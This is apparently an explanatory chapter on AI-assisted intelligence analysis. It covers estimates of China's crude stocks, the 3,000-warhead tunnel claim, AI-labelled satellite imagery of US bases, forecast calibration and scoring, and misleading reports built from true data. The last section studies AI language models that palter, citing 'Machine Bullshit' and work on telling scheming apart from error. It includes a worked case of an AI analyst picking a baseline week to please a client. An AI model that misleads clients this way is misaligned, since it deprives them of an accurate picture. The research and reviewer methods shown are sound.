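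Kpler's cavern figure is a calculation. *Crude Inventories Update* (Torikata, 2025) explains how the company estimated the contents of a cavern at Jintan that can hold 15.7 million barrels. Imports to the area in 2019 and 2020 exceeded a baseline by about 52 million barrels, more than three times the cavern's capacity. Kpler assumed that the cavern had filled during those two years and divided its capacity between them. The assumption may well be right, but nobody observed the cavern filling. Kpler's customers can remove such estimates from the totals with a switch labelled "Assumed Storage", and other suppliers would do well to offer the same option.

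Kpler found that China's crude supply exceeded known uses by an average of 780,000 barrels a day between September 2025 and February 2026. Its *Bucking the trend* calls the resulting 140 million barrels "unaccounted" oil. Kpler says it may have underestimated either storage or refining. It put refining at 15.7 million barrels a day in February, so an underestimate of 5% would account for the whole surplus. An AI analyst could easily report the unaccounted oil as a secret stockpile.

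For April 2026, Kpler estimated 1.232 billion barrels, while S&P Global's *CHINA DATA* (2026) reports an estimate of 1.36 billion from Ursa Space, a satellite analysis company. Kpler's figure includes about 100 million barrels in caverns. Ursa's apparently doesn't, since an analyst in S&P Global's *Chinese refineries keep runs steady despite Strait of Hormuz closure* (2026) said that underground storage must make the true level higher than the satellite data showed. Comparing only the visible tanks therefore widens the gap from 128 million barrels to about 228 million. Different lists of tanks or assumed wall heights could cause a gap that large, but random errors in reading shadows are far too small to do so.

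Changes are often easier to estimate than totals. If a program puts every tank lid a metre too high in both November and December, the error disappears when an analyst subtracts one month from the other. Kpler and Vortexa both found that stocks rose by 35 million barrels in December 2025, although their totals were 76 million apart. Different methods can still disagree about a change. For June 2026, the International Energy Agency's *Oil Market Report* (2026) shows a fall of 41 million barrels, while Russell (2026), in *China Taps Crude Inventories ... Again*, uses official trade and refining data to calculate a fall of 940,000 barrels a day, or about 28 million over the month.

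### Whose oil it is, and what it is for

The EIA calls all of China's nearly 1.4 billion barrels strategic, but estimates that the government itself holds only about 360 million. It includes the commercial oil because China has reportedly told its national oil companies since 2024 to keep emergency supplies in commercial storage. Arciniegas Rueda, van Soest and Patel (2026), in *China's strategic petroleum reserve as a geoeconomic tool*, a report from the research organisation RAND, adds that a 2025 law lets the state direct the use of company reserves in an emergency. That is a reasonable case for counting company oil, but the choice determines how China compares with the United States:

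| What the comparison counts | China | United States | China's stock relative to the US stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government oil in both countries | 360 million barrels | 413 million | 0.9 times |
| Government and commercial oil in both | 1.4 billion | 824 million | 1.7 times |
| All oil in China, government oil in the US | 1.4 billion | 413 million | 3.4 times |

Voronoi's *Ranked* (2026), a chart based on later EIA data, makes the comparison in the last row, with 1.46 billion barrels in China against 283 million in the United States. Its note describes the figures as stocks owned by governments and national oil companies but doesn't mention that China's figure includes commercial oil.

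Oil & Gas Journal's *Rystad* puts China's oil storage capacity at 2.03 billion barrels at the end of 2024, with another 124 million due in 2025. An analyst who reported that capacity as oil in storage would give a figure about 50% higher than even the EIA's total.

Some commentators infer a purpose from the stock. The blog Awesome Capital (2026) cites the energy analyst John Kemp for the idea that stockpiling is a "strategic warning indicator" of a war over Taiwan. But a country would fill its tanks if it either expected a blockade or found cheap oil. Nearly half of the increase in Li's data went into privately owned tanks, particularly in Shandong province, where independent refiners were buying heavily discounted crude from sanctioned suppliers. Their purchases are poor evidence of a government war plan. The RAND report, by contrast, describes how China could use its oil to put pressure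 on other countries, and states that it did not examine whether China intends to.

### Warheads inferred from tunnels

In 2011 Phillip Karber, a professor at Georgetown University, and a group of students published a study of China's underground military tunnels. The students used satellite images, blogs and military journals, according to VOA's *US Experts Question Report on China Nuclear Arsenal*. They concluded that the growing number of tunnels and missiles suggested a larger nuclear arsenal than outsiders had thought. The study suggested that China might have as many as 3,000 warheads, when the Pentagon estimated about 250.

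Karber asked why China would need such a long tunnel network for only a few hundred warheads. Carnegie Endowment (2011) answered that China might build 3,000 miles of tunnels precisely to protect a small force. A country with few warheads has more to lose from a surprise attack, so the network's length is not clearly evidence of a large arsenal and could fit 300 warheads as well as 3,000.

The figure of 3,000 warheads was poorly sourced and didn't come from measuring the tunnels, but the large file of evidence on tunnels made it look well supported. Kulacki (2011), in *More on the Chinese Warhead Issue*, observed that most of the material the students collected was about tunnels, while the warhead figures were 10 to 15 times most estimates. Arms Control Wonk (2011) traced those figures to Chinese blog posts discussing an essay, whose author attributed them to a leaked document published by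 a Hong Kong magazine.

In *No, China Does Not Have 3,000 Nuclear Weapons*, the Federation of American Scientists judged the estimate of 3,000 weapons to be about ten times too high. It also disputed what some of the images showed. It concluded that one facility was probably a munitions depot rather than a base for mobile missile launchers, based on the dimensions of the roads there.

The most useful objection was that a country can't have more warheads than its nuclear material allows, however many tunnels it digs. Jeffrey Lewis, an arms control researcher, had dismissed speculation about thousands of warheads by citing declassified American estimates of China's nuclear material, according to Space Daily. Those estimates are uncertain too, and Kulacki told VOA that he was not necessarily defending the Pentagon's figure and agreed with Karber that "we don't know".

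### Aircraft labelled by AI

In early 2026, AI produced some of the observations of American forces in the Middle East. MizarVision, a company founded in Hangzhou in 2021, combines Western and Chinese data and uses AI to identify ships, aircraft and missile defences, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). In late February, days before the United States and Israel attacked Iran, it published labelled satellite images of these forces. NDTV's *China's Eyes In Space Exposed US War Machine Before 1st Bomb Fell* gives the count at Al Udeid, a base in Qatar, on 26 February as one KC-135 tanker, two C-130 transports and about seven attack helicopters.

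NDTV repeated these counts without checking them independently. Army Recognition's *Iran Uses Chinese AI Satellite Imagery to Target U.S. Military Bases* reports that American defence intelligence believed Iranian forces were using the images to refine their targeting. If so, the images were useful, but that doesn't show how many labels were right, because an attacker can hit a row of parked aircraft even if the software has confused two types.

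In a proper check, a reviewer who hasn't seen the labels would first count the aircraft in the same images. The reviewer could then compare that count with another company's image from the same day and with ADS-B tracks of aircraft landing at the base. Each label needs its own error rate, because software that mistakes one type for another may do so on every image, and adding images wouldn't correct that. Independent checks may also have become harder. OECD's *Chinese AI Firms Expose U.S. Military Movements During Iran Conflict*, an AI-generated incident summary, says that the United States asked for the distribution of satellite imagery to stop.

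Even a perfect count would miss aircraft in hangars or in the air, and it wouldn't show the crews' orders. IntelliNews' *China's high quality commercial satellites images upend the space-based intelligence balance* describes an image of Prince Sultan Air Base in Saudi Arabia with about a fifth of America's E-3 radar aircraft on the ground, or roughly six from a fleet of about 30. The E-3's large round radar housing makes this identification more believable than most.

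IntelliNews wrote after the attack that the aircraft had shown its "imminence" more than a week before it began. Sending six of 30 rare aircraft to one base leaves fewer for use elsewhere, so it is better evidence than sending a few fighters would be. But a government might also send those six to threaten Iran, or to defend its bases against an Iranian strike. As with the surges of tanker aircraft, the count's value as a warning depends on how often the same build-up led to no attack.

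IntelliNews also took the image as a strong sign that China was sharing satellite pictures with Iran, but MizarVision had put its images online, where Iran could see them without help from the Chinese government.

### Reporting a range

Analysts should give an estimate of something unseen as a range and state which assumption affects it most. They can find that assumption by changing each one in turn and recording how much the estimate changes. For the 2,000 tanks in the earlier example, random errors in reading the shadows change the total by about 1.4 million barrels, and a one-metre error in every wall height changes it by 63 million. If there were also caverns able to hold 117 million barrels, the combined capacity of the five that Torikata lists, the total would depend most on whether they were full. A report that gave only "plus or minus 1.4 million" would leave out the larger uncertainties.

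The lowest and highest published estimates are a convenient starting range, but the true figure may lie outside it. The EIA lists Vortexa and Kpler among its sources, so the three estimates are not independent, and all of them could miss stocks in the same caverns.

For China's oil, an AI analyst could write: "At the end of 2025, China held roughly 1.1 to 1.4 billion barrels of crude in government and company stocks. The lower figure covers above-ground tanks. The higher one depends partly on assuming that crude went into storage if refineries did not appear to use it. The government's share was perhaps 360 million barrels. These data do not show what the oil is for." If the client had asked only about strategic oil, the range would be 360 million to 1.4 billion barrels, and the analyst should explain that almost all of the spread comes from the definition of "strategic".

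The same method works for forces. The image of Prince Sultan Air Base supports an estimate of "about six E-3s in the open, and possibly more under cover". The upper limit on the number of Chinese warheads would be the estimated nuclear material divided by the amount each warhead needs, regardless of how long the tunnels are.

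## Checking whether stated probabilities match outcomes

A range such as "1.1 to 1.4 billion barrels" shows how far off an estimate might be. For an event that either happens or doesn't, such as an attack next month, an AI analyst can give a probability instead. A single outcome rarely proves that probability wrong, because events with a 20% chance do sometimes happen. A long list of forecasts is a better test, since about a fifth of the events rated at 20% should happen. The match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen is called calibration.

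Almost none of the evidence on calibration comes from tracking data. The dashboard World Monitor uses ship and aircraft feeds among many others, but it calculates its probabilities with fixed rules. The tests of language models used questions about politics, prices, conflict statistics and mathematics. Research on words such as "likely" began with human analysts and their readers.

### The Brier score

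The usual measure of a forecasting record is the Brier score, the average squared gap between stated probabilities and outcomes:

Brier score = [(p₁ − o₁)² + (p₂ − o₂)² + … + (pₙ − oₙ)²] ÷ n

Each p is a stated probability, each o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, and n is the number of forecasts. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't.

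Take again the ten tankers with the same record as the Halden Rose, two of which were supplying stockpiles, and suppose inspectors board all ten. An analyst who gave every tanker the same probability would score as follows:

| Probability stated for each tanker | Brier score |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.20 |
| 20% | 0.16 |
| 50% | 0.25 |
| 60% | 0.32 |
| 100% | 0.80 |

The accurate figure of 20% scores best. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* calls the Brier score "strictly proper", which means forecasters get their best expected score by stating the probability they actually believe.

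Scores on different sets of questions aren't comparable. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) point out in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* that a forecaster who always states the correct base rate b can expect a score of b(1 − b). That is 0.25 for coin flips, but 0.0099 for attacks that begin in 1% of weeks.

This makes useful skill at forecasting rare events hard to see. In the earlier invented example, a surge of tanker aircraft came before 8 of 10 attacks. An analyst who said 7.5% after each surge and 0.2% in other weeks would score 0.0094, barely better than the 0.0099 scored by someone who ignored flight data and said 1% every week. Overreach is easier to see, since an analyst who said 50% after every surge would score about 0.029, roughly three times as bad as saying 1% every week.

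### World Monitor's withdrawn scorecard

Besides its alerts about possible strike packages, World Monitor publishes forecasts of conflicts, market moves and other events. *We Grade Our Own Forecasts* (Habib, 2026) reported the results of 32 of these forecasts as of 22 July 2026. The company withdrew the figures in October after an audit found that the scoring program had recorded some outcomes without reading the data that decide them, counted some forecasts more than once, and scored some at a different probability from the one first published. The results are still useful for practising how to read a calibration table, but they are not evidence of the product's accuracy.

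| Stated probability | Forecasts | Average stated | Expected to come true | Came true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10% | 4 | 8% | 0.3 | 0 |
| 10–20% | 2 | 11% | 0.2 | 0 |
| 30–40% | 4 | 33% | 1.3 | 1 |
| 40–50% | 9 | 43% | 3.9 | 2 |
| 50–60% | 8 | 54% | 4.3 | 1 |
| 60–70% | 5 | 62% | 3.1 | 1 |

The fourth column is the number of forecasts multiplied by their average probability. If a forecaster is well calibrated, the last two columns roughly match. They match for the ten forecasts below 40%. But the 22 forecasts between 40% and 70% averaged 51%. About 11 of those events should have happened, and only 4 did.

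A single row is weak evidence, because a well-calibrated forecaster who made five forecasts at 62% would see one or none come true about 7% of the time. For the bottom three rows together, the chance that such a forecaster would see four or fewer of the 22 events happen is less than 1 in 500, if the events were independent. They may not have been, because several forecasts about one crisis can fail together, and duplicates make the sample look larger than it is.

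The overall Brier score was 0.202. Habib compared it with the 0.25 from always saying 50%, but that is an easy standard to beat because most of these events didn't happen. Stating the overall rate, 5 in 32, every time would have scored about 0.13. Nobody could have known that rate in advance, but any fixed probability from 0% to 42% would have beaten 0.202, including 0%, which would have scored 0.156.

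A standard formula, the Murphy decomposition, shows where a score comes from. Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, apply it to language models:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Despite its name, reliability measures miscalibration. It is the average squared gap between the stated and actual rates in each row. Resolution measures how much the actual rates differ between rows, so a higher value is better. Uncertainty is b(1 − b) for the whole set. World Monitor's table gives 0.085 − 0.007 + 0.132 = 0.210, slightly more than the published 0.202 because the table groups and rounds the forecasts. Perfect recalibration would have removed the 0.085, but the low resolution means the forecasts barely separated the events that happened from those that didn't.

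The 32 forecasts were also only a small part of the record. World Monitor had voided the other 92 of its 124 resolved entries (74%) because their criteria were too vague to judge. By comparison, the forecasting platform Metaculus annulled 30 of 327 questions (9%) in its spring 2026 tournament for AI systems. If vague forecasts are wrong more often than precise ones, voiding them makes the record look better than it should.

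Scoring a later probability can have the same effect. Suppose a system gives a port a 50% chance of closing within a month, lowers that to 5% on the 29th day, and the port stays open. The original forecast scores 0.25 and the revised one 0.0025.

Readers would have learned little about language models even from accurate figures. According to World Monitor's *AI Forecasts*, fixed rules set the probabilities and a language model writes the text around them, although a model's reading of some signals feeds into the rules. When a forecast matches a question on a prediction market, where people bet on events, the published probability is a weighted average of the rules' estimate (60%) and the market price (40%). The company's system leaves forecasts about military deployments for a language model to judge later, because no single data feed settles them.

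### How well language models forecast

Li and colleagues asked language models 3,000 questions from the prediction market Polymarket, without letting them search for information. On the later questions, four Claude models scored between 0.183 and 0.192, compared with 0.216 for always stating the base rate. Claude Opus 4.6 did slightly worse than the older Opus 4.1.

The paper treats questions settled from 30 June 2025 onward as too recent to be in the models' training data. But it lists training cutoffs after that date for three of the four Claude models, so those three could have learned some of the answers. Opus 4.1 had the best score despite its earlier cutoff, so memorised answers probably don't explain the modest advantage over the base rate.

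Newer systems that can search do much better. Metaculus runs tournaments in which AI systems forecast future events, and it hides the professional forecasters' answers so that the systems can't copy them. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points per question, a gap far too small to distinguish from luck. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had led by 20 points.

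In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems' scores on the institute's benchmark were statistically indistinguishable from those of superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. The institute last collected the superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so the comparison relies on an extrapolation.

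In the version of ForecastBench that Paleka and colleagues examined, 3,220 of the 6,402 questions came from ACLED, a database of political violence. These questions follow fixed templates, and most are about whether the number of incidents in a region will rise. A good score on them is evidence that a system can forecast reported incidents, but much weaker evidence that it can explain why a tanker stopped broadcasting its position.

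#### Copying market prices

ForecastBench gives many systems the current market price along with the question, so a system can score well by repeating that price. According to Good Judgment's *Not So Fast*, GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it saw. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has a commercial interest in this criticism.

In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) checked how much the forecasters had added to the market prices. Of 527 entries with enough settled market questions, 442 scored significantly worse than the price, and none was demonstrably better after a correction for the number of tests. On a scale where always saying 50% scores 50 and perfect foresight scores 100, ForecastBench's own baseline models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. Submitting the price unchanged would have scored about 70.9.

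As Dominus notes, a forecast close to the price doesn't prove that the system copied it, since a system can reach a similar number independently. Models can also improve on prices. *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* (2026) describes a model that detected inconsistencies among the prices for seven possible levels of January rainfall in Dallas, and so gave those prices less weight.

An AI analyst rarely has a market price for the question it must answer. For example, no public market gave odds on whether the invented Halden Rose was filling a secret stockpile. A system that depends on market prices could lose most of its accuracy on such a question.

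#### Outcomes that leak into tests

To avoid waiting months for results, researchers often run backtests, in which a model forecasts past events as if they hadn't happened yet. This works only if the model has no information about what happened. For instance, a model tested on images of American aircraft from February 2026 may have had access to reports of the attack on Iran that followed.

The choice of questions can also give away answers. Suppose researchers run a backtest in December 2026 using only settled questions, and one asks whether a country will attack its neighbour before 2030. That question can't settle as "no" until 2030, so the answer must be "yes". Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one published dataset had settled early in this way. Search tools can give away answers too. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) warns that later articles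 get past date filters when their recorded dates are wrong.

A small leak of information about the outcome can improve a forecast's score a lot. In *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, Zhang and Stadie (2026) model a leak as a shift in the forecast towards the true outcome. If a leak moves a forecast from 40% to 70%, halfway to 100%, and the event happens, the Brier score improves from 0.36 to 0.09, which is three quarters of the possible improvement.

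Researchers usually look for leaks by comparing a model's scores before and after its training cutoff. Zhang and Stadie show that this comparison is unreliable. Four of the five leading models they tested appeared to have leaks even on questions that all settled after their cutoffs. Models know more about the period near their cutoff, so they can legitimately do better on earlier questions. Recording forecasts before the event avoids the problem.

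#### Correcting the numbers afterwards

If a system's probabilities are consistently wrong in the same way, its developers can adjust them. A common method, Platt scaling, works on log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds:

new log-odds = a × old log-odds + b

In Platt scaling, developers choose a and b to fit past outcomes. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) sets a to about 1.73, which pushes probabilities away from 50%. With b at zero, 70% becomes 81% and 20% becomes 8%. The adjustment improved the forecaster's accuracy. But in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026), Yuan, Alur and colleagues applied Platt scaling to a forecaster built on GPT-5.1, and its Brier score got 1.7% worse.

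The right correction depends on the error. Based on World Monitor's table, the correction would lower the probabilities rather than make them more extreme. With a at 1 and b at −1.5, a forecast of 50% becomes 18%. However, an adjustment fitted to 32 doubtful results might fail on the next 32. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) says its own results for this kind of correction may be optimistic, because forecasts about the same question could appear in both the fitting data and the test data.

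Platt scaling normally leaves the forecasts in the same order, so a system that rates an innocent tanker as more suspicious than a guilty one will still do so after the adjustment.

Yuan and colleagues trained a second model to read the forecaster's reasoning on several related questions and resolve contradictions, which improved the Brier score by 9.3%. A reviewer can do a simple version of this by hand. If an AI analyst gives an attack a 30% chance within a week and a 20% chance within a month, at least one number is wrong, because any attack within the week also falls within the month.

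### When a model should decline to answer

Sometimes the record can't settle a question about a ship, and the right answer is to say so. The studies below test whether models' answers reflect such limits, but none uses tracking data.

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko et al., 2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets, which included questions with unknown answers, false premises or missing details. Larger models were little better at declining to answer, and training models to reason step by step made them 24% worse at it on average. Careful instructions helped but didn't solve the problem.

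*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai and colleagues, also from 2025) argues that common tests encourage this behaviour. Most give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can only raise the score. On a set of short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong, and declined to answer 1%. GPT-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and declined to answer 52%. A ranking by right answers alone would put o4-mini first, although it made nearly three times as many errors.

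Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold, t, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. At a threshold of 90%, a model loses 9 points for a wrong answer and gains 1 for a correct one. If it is 90% sure, its expected score from answering is zero (0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 9 = 0), so it should answer only if it is more confident than that. These models are more than a year old, and newer ones may decline to answer more readily.

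A threshold works only if the model's estimates of its own chances are accurate. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026) reports a test in which a model estimated its chance of solving each of 87 open mathematical problems. The estimates averaged 62%, but the model solved only 9 of the problems, or about 10%. Its Brier score was 0.351, worse than if it had estimated 50% for every problem.

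The model's estimates helped to rank the problems, although the high ones were too high. It solved 6 of the 26 problems that it gave itself at least a 70% chance of solving, and only 3 of the other 61. If an AI analyst's confidence behaves similarly, a reviewer could use it to decide which leads to follow first, but shouldn't treat a stated 70% as the actual probability that a lead is correct.

### Turning "likely" into a number

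Intelligence reports often express uncertainty in words, and analysts can't score a word until they agree on what it means. In *Using inferred probabilities to measure the accuracy of imprecise forecasts*, Lehner, Michelson and colleagues (2012) observed that most real-world forecasts are vague about both the event and its probability, as in "Tensions will probably worsen".

Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203), which sets writing standards for US intelligence analysts, gives numerical ranges for seven pairs of terms:

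| Terms | Probability |
|---|---|
| Almost no chance, remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely, highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely, improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance, roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely, probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely, highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain, nearly certain | 95–99% |

The scale does not include "may", "could" or "possible". "The tanker may have loaded at sea" is a reasonable sentence, but it does not commit the analyst to a particular probability, so nobody can score it.

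The ranges for terms like "likely" are too wide for precise scoring. If a "likely" event happens, the Brier score is 0.20 when the analyst meant 55% and 0.04 when the analyst meant 80%. If it doesn't happen, the scores are 0.30 and 0.64. An organisation that wants to check its record should have analysts write down a number before the outcome is known, or agree in advance to use the middle of each range.

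Describing probabilities in words can also hide an important change. If a tanker surge raises the chance of an attack from 1% to 7.5%, the description changes from "remote" to "very unlikely". Both sound reassuring, and a reader needs the percentages to see that the danger has risen more than sevenfold.

Experts can read the same phrase very differently. In 1951 an American intelligence estimate called an attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, one of the officials responsible for the estimate, later asked colleagues who had approved the wording what odds they had in mind. Their answers ranged from about 20% to 80%, he wrote in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964).

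Readers can misread probability terms even when a published scale defines them. In a study published in 2014, Budescu and colleagues tested how people in 24 countries interpreted the terms on the UN climate panel's scale. Readers placed the terms closer to 50% than the panel intended. Printing the numerical range beside each term brought their interpretations closer to the official meaning.

Language models can also misjudge how confident a speaker is. In *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans* (2024), Belém and colleagues asked models and people what probability a speaker had in mind when using a term such as "likely". Seven of ten models gave broadly human-like answers. But the models' answers depended much more than people's on whether the statement was true, even though the question was about the speaker's belief.

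An AI analyst that summarises human reports could change the confidence they express without changing any facts. If an officer writes that a transfer at sea was "unlikely" and other information leads the model to rate it as more likely, the summary might give a higher probability than the officer meant. A reviewer can catch this by comparing the number in the summary with the ICD 203 range for the officer's original word.

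### Claims about the past that nobody resolves

*Forecast verification*, a guide to checking forecasts, compares a forecast to an experiment, which isn't complete until someone knows the outcome. Whether the Halden Rose was filling a secret stockpile is a question about the past, and we may never learn the answer, so a good forecasting record is weak support for any conclusion about it.

Suppose a system makes 100 forecasts at 70% and 70 of the events happen. Its calibration is perfect and its Brier score is 0.21. Suppose it also assigns 70% to each of 100 claims that a ship stopped broadcasting its position to hide something, and only 10 of those claims are true. The Brier score for those claims would be 0.45. But if nobody learns why the ships stopped broadcasting, nobody can calculate that score, and the system's published record still shows perfect calibration.

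Skill at assigning probabilities to forecasts may carry over to claims about secret motives. A system that gives cautious numbers when evidence about the future is thin may do the same for the past, and one that is badly overconfident in its forecasts probably shouldn't be trusted on motives either. But forecasts can draw on past frequencies, current news and market prices. For secret motives, past frequencies are unreliable because undiscovered cases are never counted. Developers also can't use Platt scaling on these claims without a set of known answers.

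Calibration can differ between topics even when all the outcomes are known. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) summarises an analysis of about a million settled questions and contracts. Collective forecasts generally matched how often events happened, but were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas.

A forecaster can be well calibrated without knowing anything about the particular case. Paleka and colleagues imagine one who gives each of 100 cardinals a 1% chance of becoming pope. One of them does, so the forecasts are perfectly calibrated, but they don't help anyone pick the winner. A second forecaster gives 10% to each of five favourites, including the eventual pope, and 0.5% to each of the others. These forecasts are more useful but look worse calibrated. Similarly, if two of ten tankers warrant boarding, an analyst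 who says "20%" about each is well calibrated but can't tell an inspector which two to board.

An inspection, a trial or a leaked document does settle some claims about the past, but these cases are rarely a fair sample. Suppose 100 tankers stop broadcasting their positions, and an AI analyst gives each a 70% chance of supplying a secret stockpile. Inspectors acting on tip-offs board ten of them and find that seven were supplying it. The 70% estimate looks right, but if none of the other 90 tankers were supplying the stockpile, the true rate across all 100 was 7%.

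A reviewer can make a claim about the past easier to test by asking what should happen next if it is true. For example, the AI analyst might say that if the Halden Rose was filling a stockpile, there is an 80% chance it will unload within 60 days at a site with fuel tanks but no commercial terminal. Tracks and satellite images could show whether it does. If the ship unloads at an ordinary refinery instead, the stockpile explanation becomes less likely. If it does unload at such a site, that supports the claim only to the extent that tankers on ordinary business seldom go there.

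## Recognising reports that mislead with true data

An AI analyst can cite real messages, state no conclusion that goes beyond them and still mislead readers, because readers also draw conclusions from which facts a writer includes. Suppose it writes only this about the Halden Rose: "The tanker fell silent at 04:00 for 19 hours. When its signal returned, its draught entry had risen from 7 metres to 11." Both sentences are true, but if every other ship in the area also disappeared from the tracking data during those hours and the analyst leaves that out, many readers will suspect the crew of hiding something.

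The experiments on this kind of deception involved people negotiating over cars and land, and the tests of language models mostly involved shopping and sales advice. In the one real case from tracking data, the American bomber flights of June 2025 misled human observers.

### True statements that deceive

In *Paltering*, Schauer and Zeckhauser (2009) divide a lie into three parts: the speaker's intent to deceive, literally false words, and a listener who ends up believing something untrue. Paltering has the same intent and effect, but the words are not false. For example, Zeckhauser, a tournament bridge player, could mention reaching the finals of a world championship without adding that a tenth of the pairs got that far.

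People can also palter through their actions. Academics with doctorates sometimes book restaurant tables as "Dr.", hoping the staff will take them for wealthy physicians. The definition excludes anyone who misleads others by accident, even through carelessness.

Schauer and Zeckhauser suspect that palters do more total harm than lies, because a palterer who gets caught can point to the exact words and claim that the listener misunderstood. They have no count of palters or lies to support this conjecture.

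Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2017), in *Artful Paltering*, asked 184 executives on a negotiation course how often they misled people. In some or most of their negotiations, 52% said they paltered (misled people with true statements) and 21% said they told outright lies. The survey should be read with caution because journals have retracted other papers by a co-author, Francesca Gino, over problems with their data, though Gino denies falsifying any. Three of her four co-authors state on Many Co-Authors' *Living #49*, a page about who handled the data, that Gino helped to collect data for this survey but not for the paper's other studies, and the fourth did not know.

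In one of those other studies, 550 people imagined selling a car that had twice failed to start. A buyer asked whether it had ever had problems. Some participants could either tell the truth or lie, and 55% lied. Others could either tell the truth or palter by replying that the car had started without trouble in freezing weather the week before, and 71% paltered. More people paltered than lied, even though paltering gave them a smaller chance of a bonus than lying did.

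Another study measured what the deceived people believed. Eighty students each negotiated the sale of a piece of land, face to face, with a buyer who was secretly working for the researchers. The land was worth most if developed commercially, which the buyer planned to do. When the student asked about the buyer's plans, the buyer told the truth, lied, or paltered by saying that the firm had previously developed only residential property.

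| Buyer's answer | Sellers who expected commercial use | Average lowest price they would accept | Buyer's honesty, rated after the truth came out (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 92% | $53.6 million | 6.0 |
| Palter | 8% | $46.5 million | 3.0 |
| Lie | 3% | $45.2 million | 2.3 |

The palter distorted the sellers' beliefs almost as much as the lie, and the sellers judged it almost as harshly once they learned the truth. In a separate online study, 155 people imagined the same sale and rated how unethical the buyer's answer was. The palter averaged 4.3 out of 7, the lie 4.6 and the honest answer 3.2. In both studies, chance could explain the gap between the ratings of the palter and the lie, but the groups were too small to rule out a modest real difference.

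Palterers judged themselves much more kindly than their targets did. In an online negotiation, buyers whom the researchers had told to palter rated their own honesty at 5.0 out of 7, while the sellers rated it at 2.8. People also judged their own paltering more harshly when it answered a direct question than when nobody had asked. An intelligence report usually answers a client's question, so a client who finds paltering in one is likely to take it badly.

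### Telling a palter from honest overreach

An analyst who overreaches states an unwarranted conclusion, perhaps sincerely, but a palterer may state no conclusion and instead choose facts that will lead readers to a false one. Checks such as SmoothScore, which compare a report's conclusions with the evidence, can therefore miss paltering.

The choice of a starting date is enough to create one. Suppose an air base receives these numbers of military flights:

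| Week | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flights | 61 | 58 | 41 | 43 | 42 | 40 | 20 | 22 | 31 | 39 | 42 | 44 |

An exercise brought extra aircraft in weeks 1 and 2, and runway repairs reduced traffic in weeks 7 to 9. At the end of week 12, an analyst could truthfully write any of these sentences:

| Week 12 compared with | True statement | Likely impression |
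|---|---|---|
| Week 7 | Flights have more than doubled in five weeks | A build-up |
| The average of weeks 3 to 6 | Flights are 6% above their earlier average | A routine week |
| Week 1 | Flights have fallen by 28% in 11 weeks | A withdrawal |

The middle comparison is the fairest because neither the exercise nor the repairs affected those weeks. A reviewer can check by comparing week 12 with each of the 11 earlier weeks. Only the comparisons with the three weeks of runway repairs show a rise of more than 15%. The totals could still hide a change that matters, such as tankers replacing transport aircraft, so "routine" describes only the number of flights.

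Suppose the AI analyst wrote that flights had more than doubled. If its database query returned only weeks 7 to 12, it had no earlier weeks to compare, and the sentence is a careless but honest summary. If it retrieved all 12 weeks and the notice about the runway, but started from week 7 without mentioning the repairs, paltering is a more plausible explanation. The reviewer needs the log to tell the two cases apart because the sentence is identical in both.

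Even the log may not show why the system chose week 7. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Hallucination to Scheming* that a model's text alone can't reveal whether misleading someone served a goal. One method they list is to vary the incentives and see whether the output changes. A reviewer could give the system the same 12 weeks of data several times, sometimes saying that the client wants a larger defence budget and sometimes that the client hopes to calm the public. If the starting week regularly shifts to suit the client, the selection serves a goal. If it is always week 7, a fixed habit such as measuring every rise from the lowest point is more likely.

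This approach avoids the question of whether a language model can intend anything. Shi and colleagues define deception by its effect, as output that systematically gives people false beliefs, and treat the reason for it as a separate matter to investigate. The remedy depends on the reason, since a longer default period would fix the short query but wouldn't stop a system from choosing whichever dates please the client.

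### Paltering by language models

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, tested whether common training and prompting methods make language models palter (mislead with true statements) more. They take the word "bullshit" from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who used it for speech made without regard for its truth. Another model, OpenAI's o3-mini, labelled each response for paltering, empty rhetoric, vague "weasel words" and unverified claims.

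These labels are only a rough measure. The judge model matched the majority verdict of human raters 70% to 90% of the time, but the raters often disagreed with each other. Their agreement scored between 0.03 and 0.18 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

The researchers also calculated a Bullshit Index:

Bullshit Index = 1 − |r|

Here r is the correlation between the probability a model gives to a statement, measured with a multiple-choice question, and whether the model asserts that statement to the user. Suppose a model gives four statements probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1. If it asserts the first two and denies the others, r is 0.99 and the index is 0.01. If it asserts the first and last and denies the middle two, r is 0 and the index is 1, because its claims are uncorrelated with its estimates. A model that asserted only the two unlikely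 statements would also score 0.01, so a low index can mean either honesty or systematic lying.

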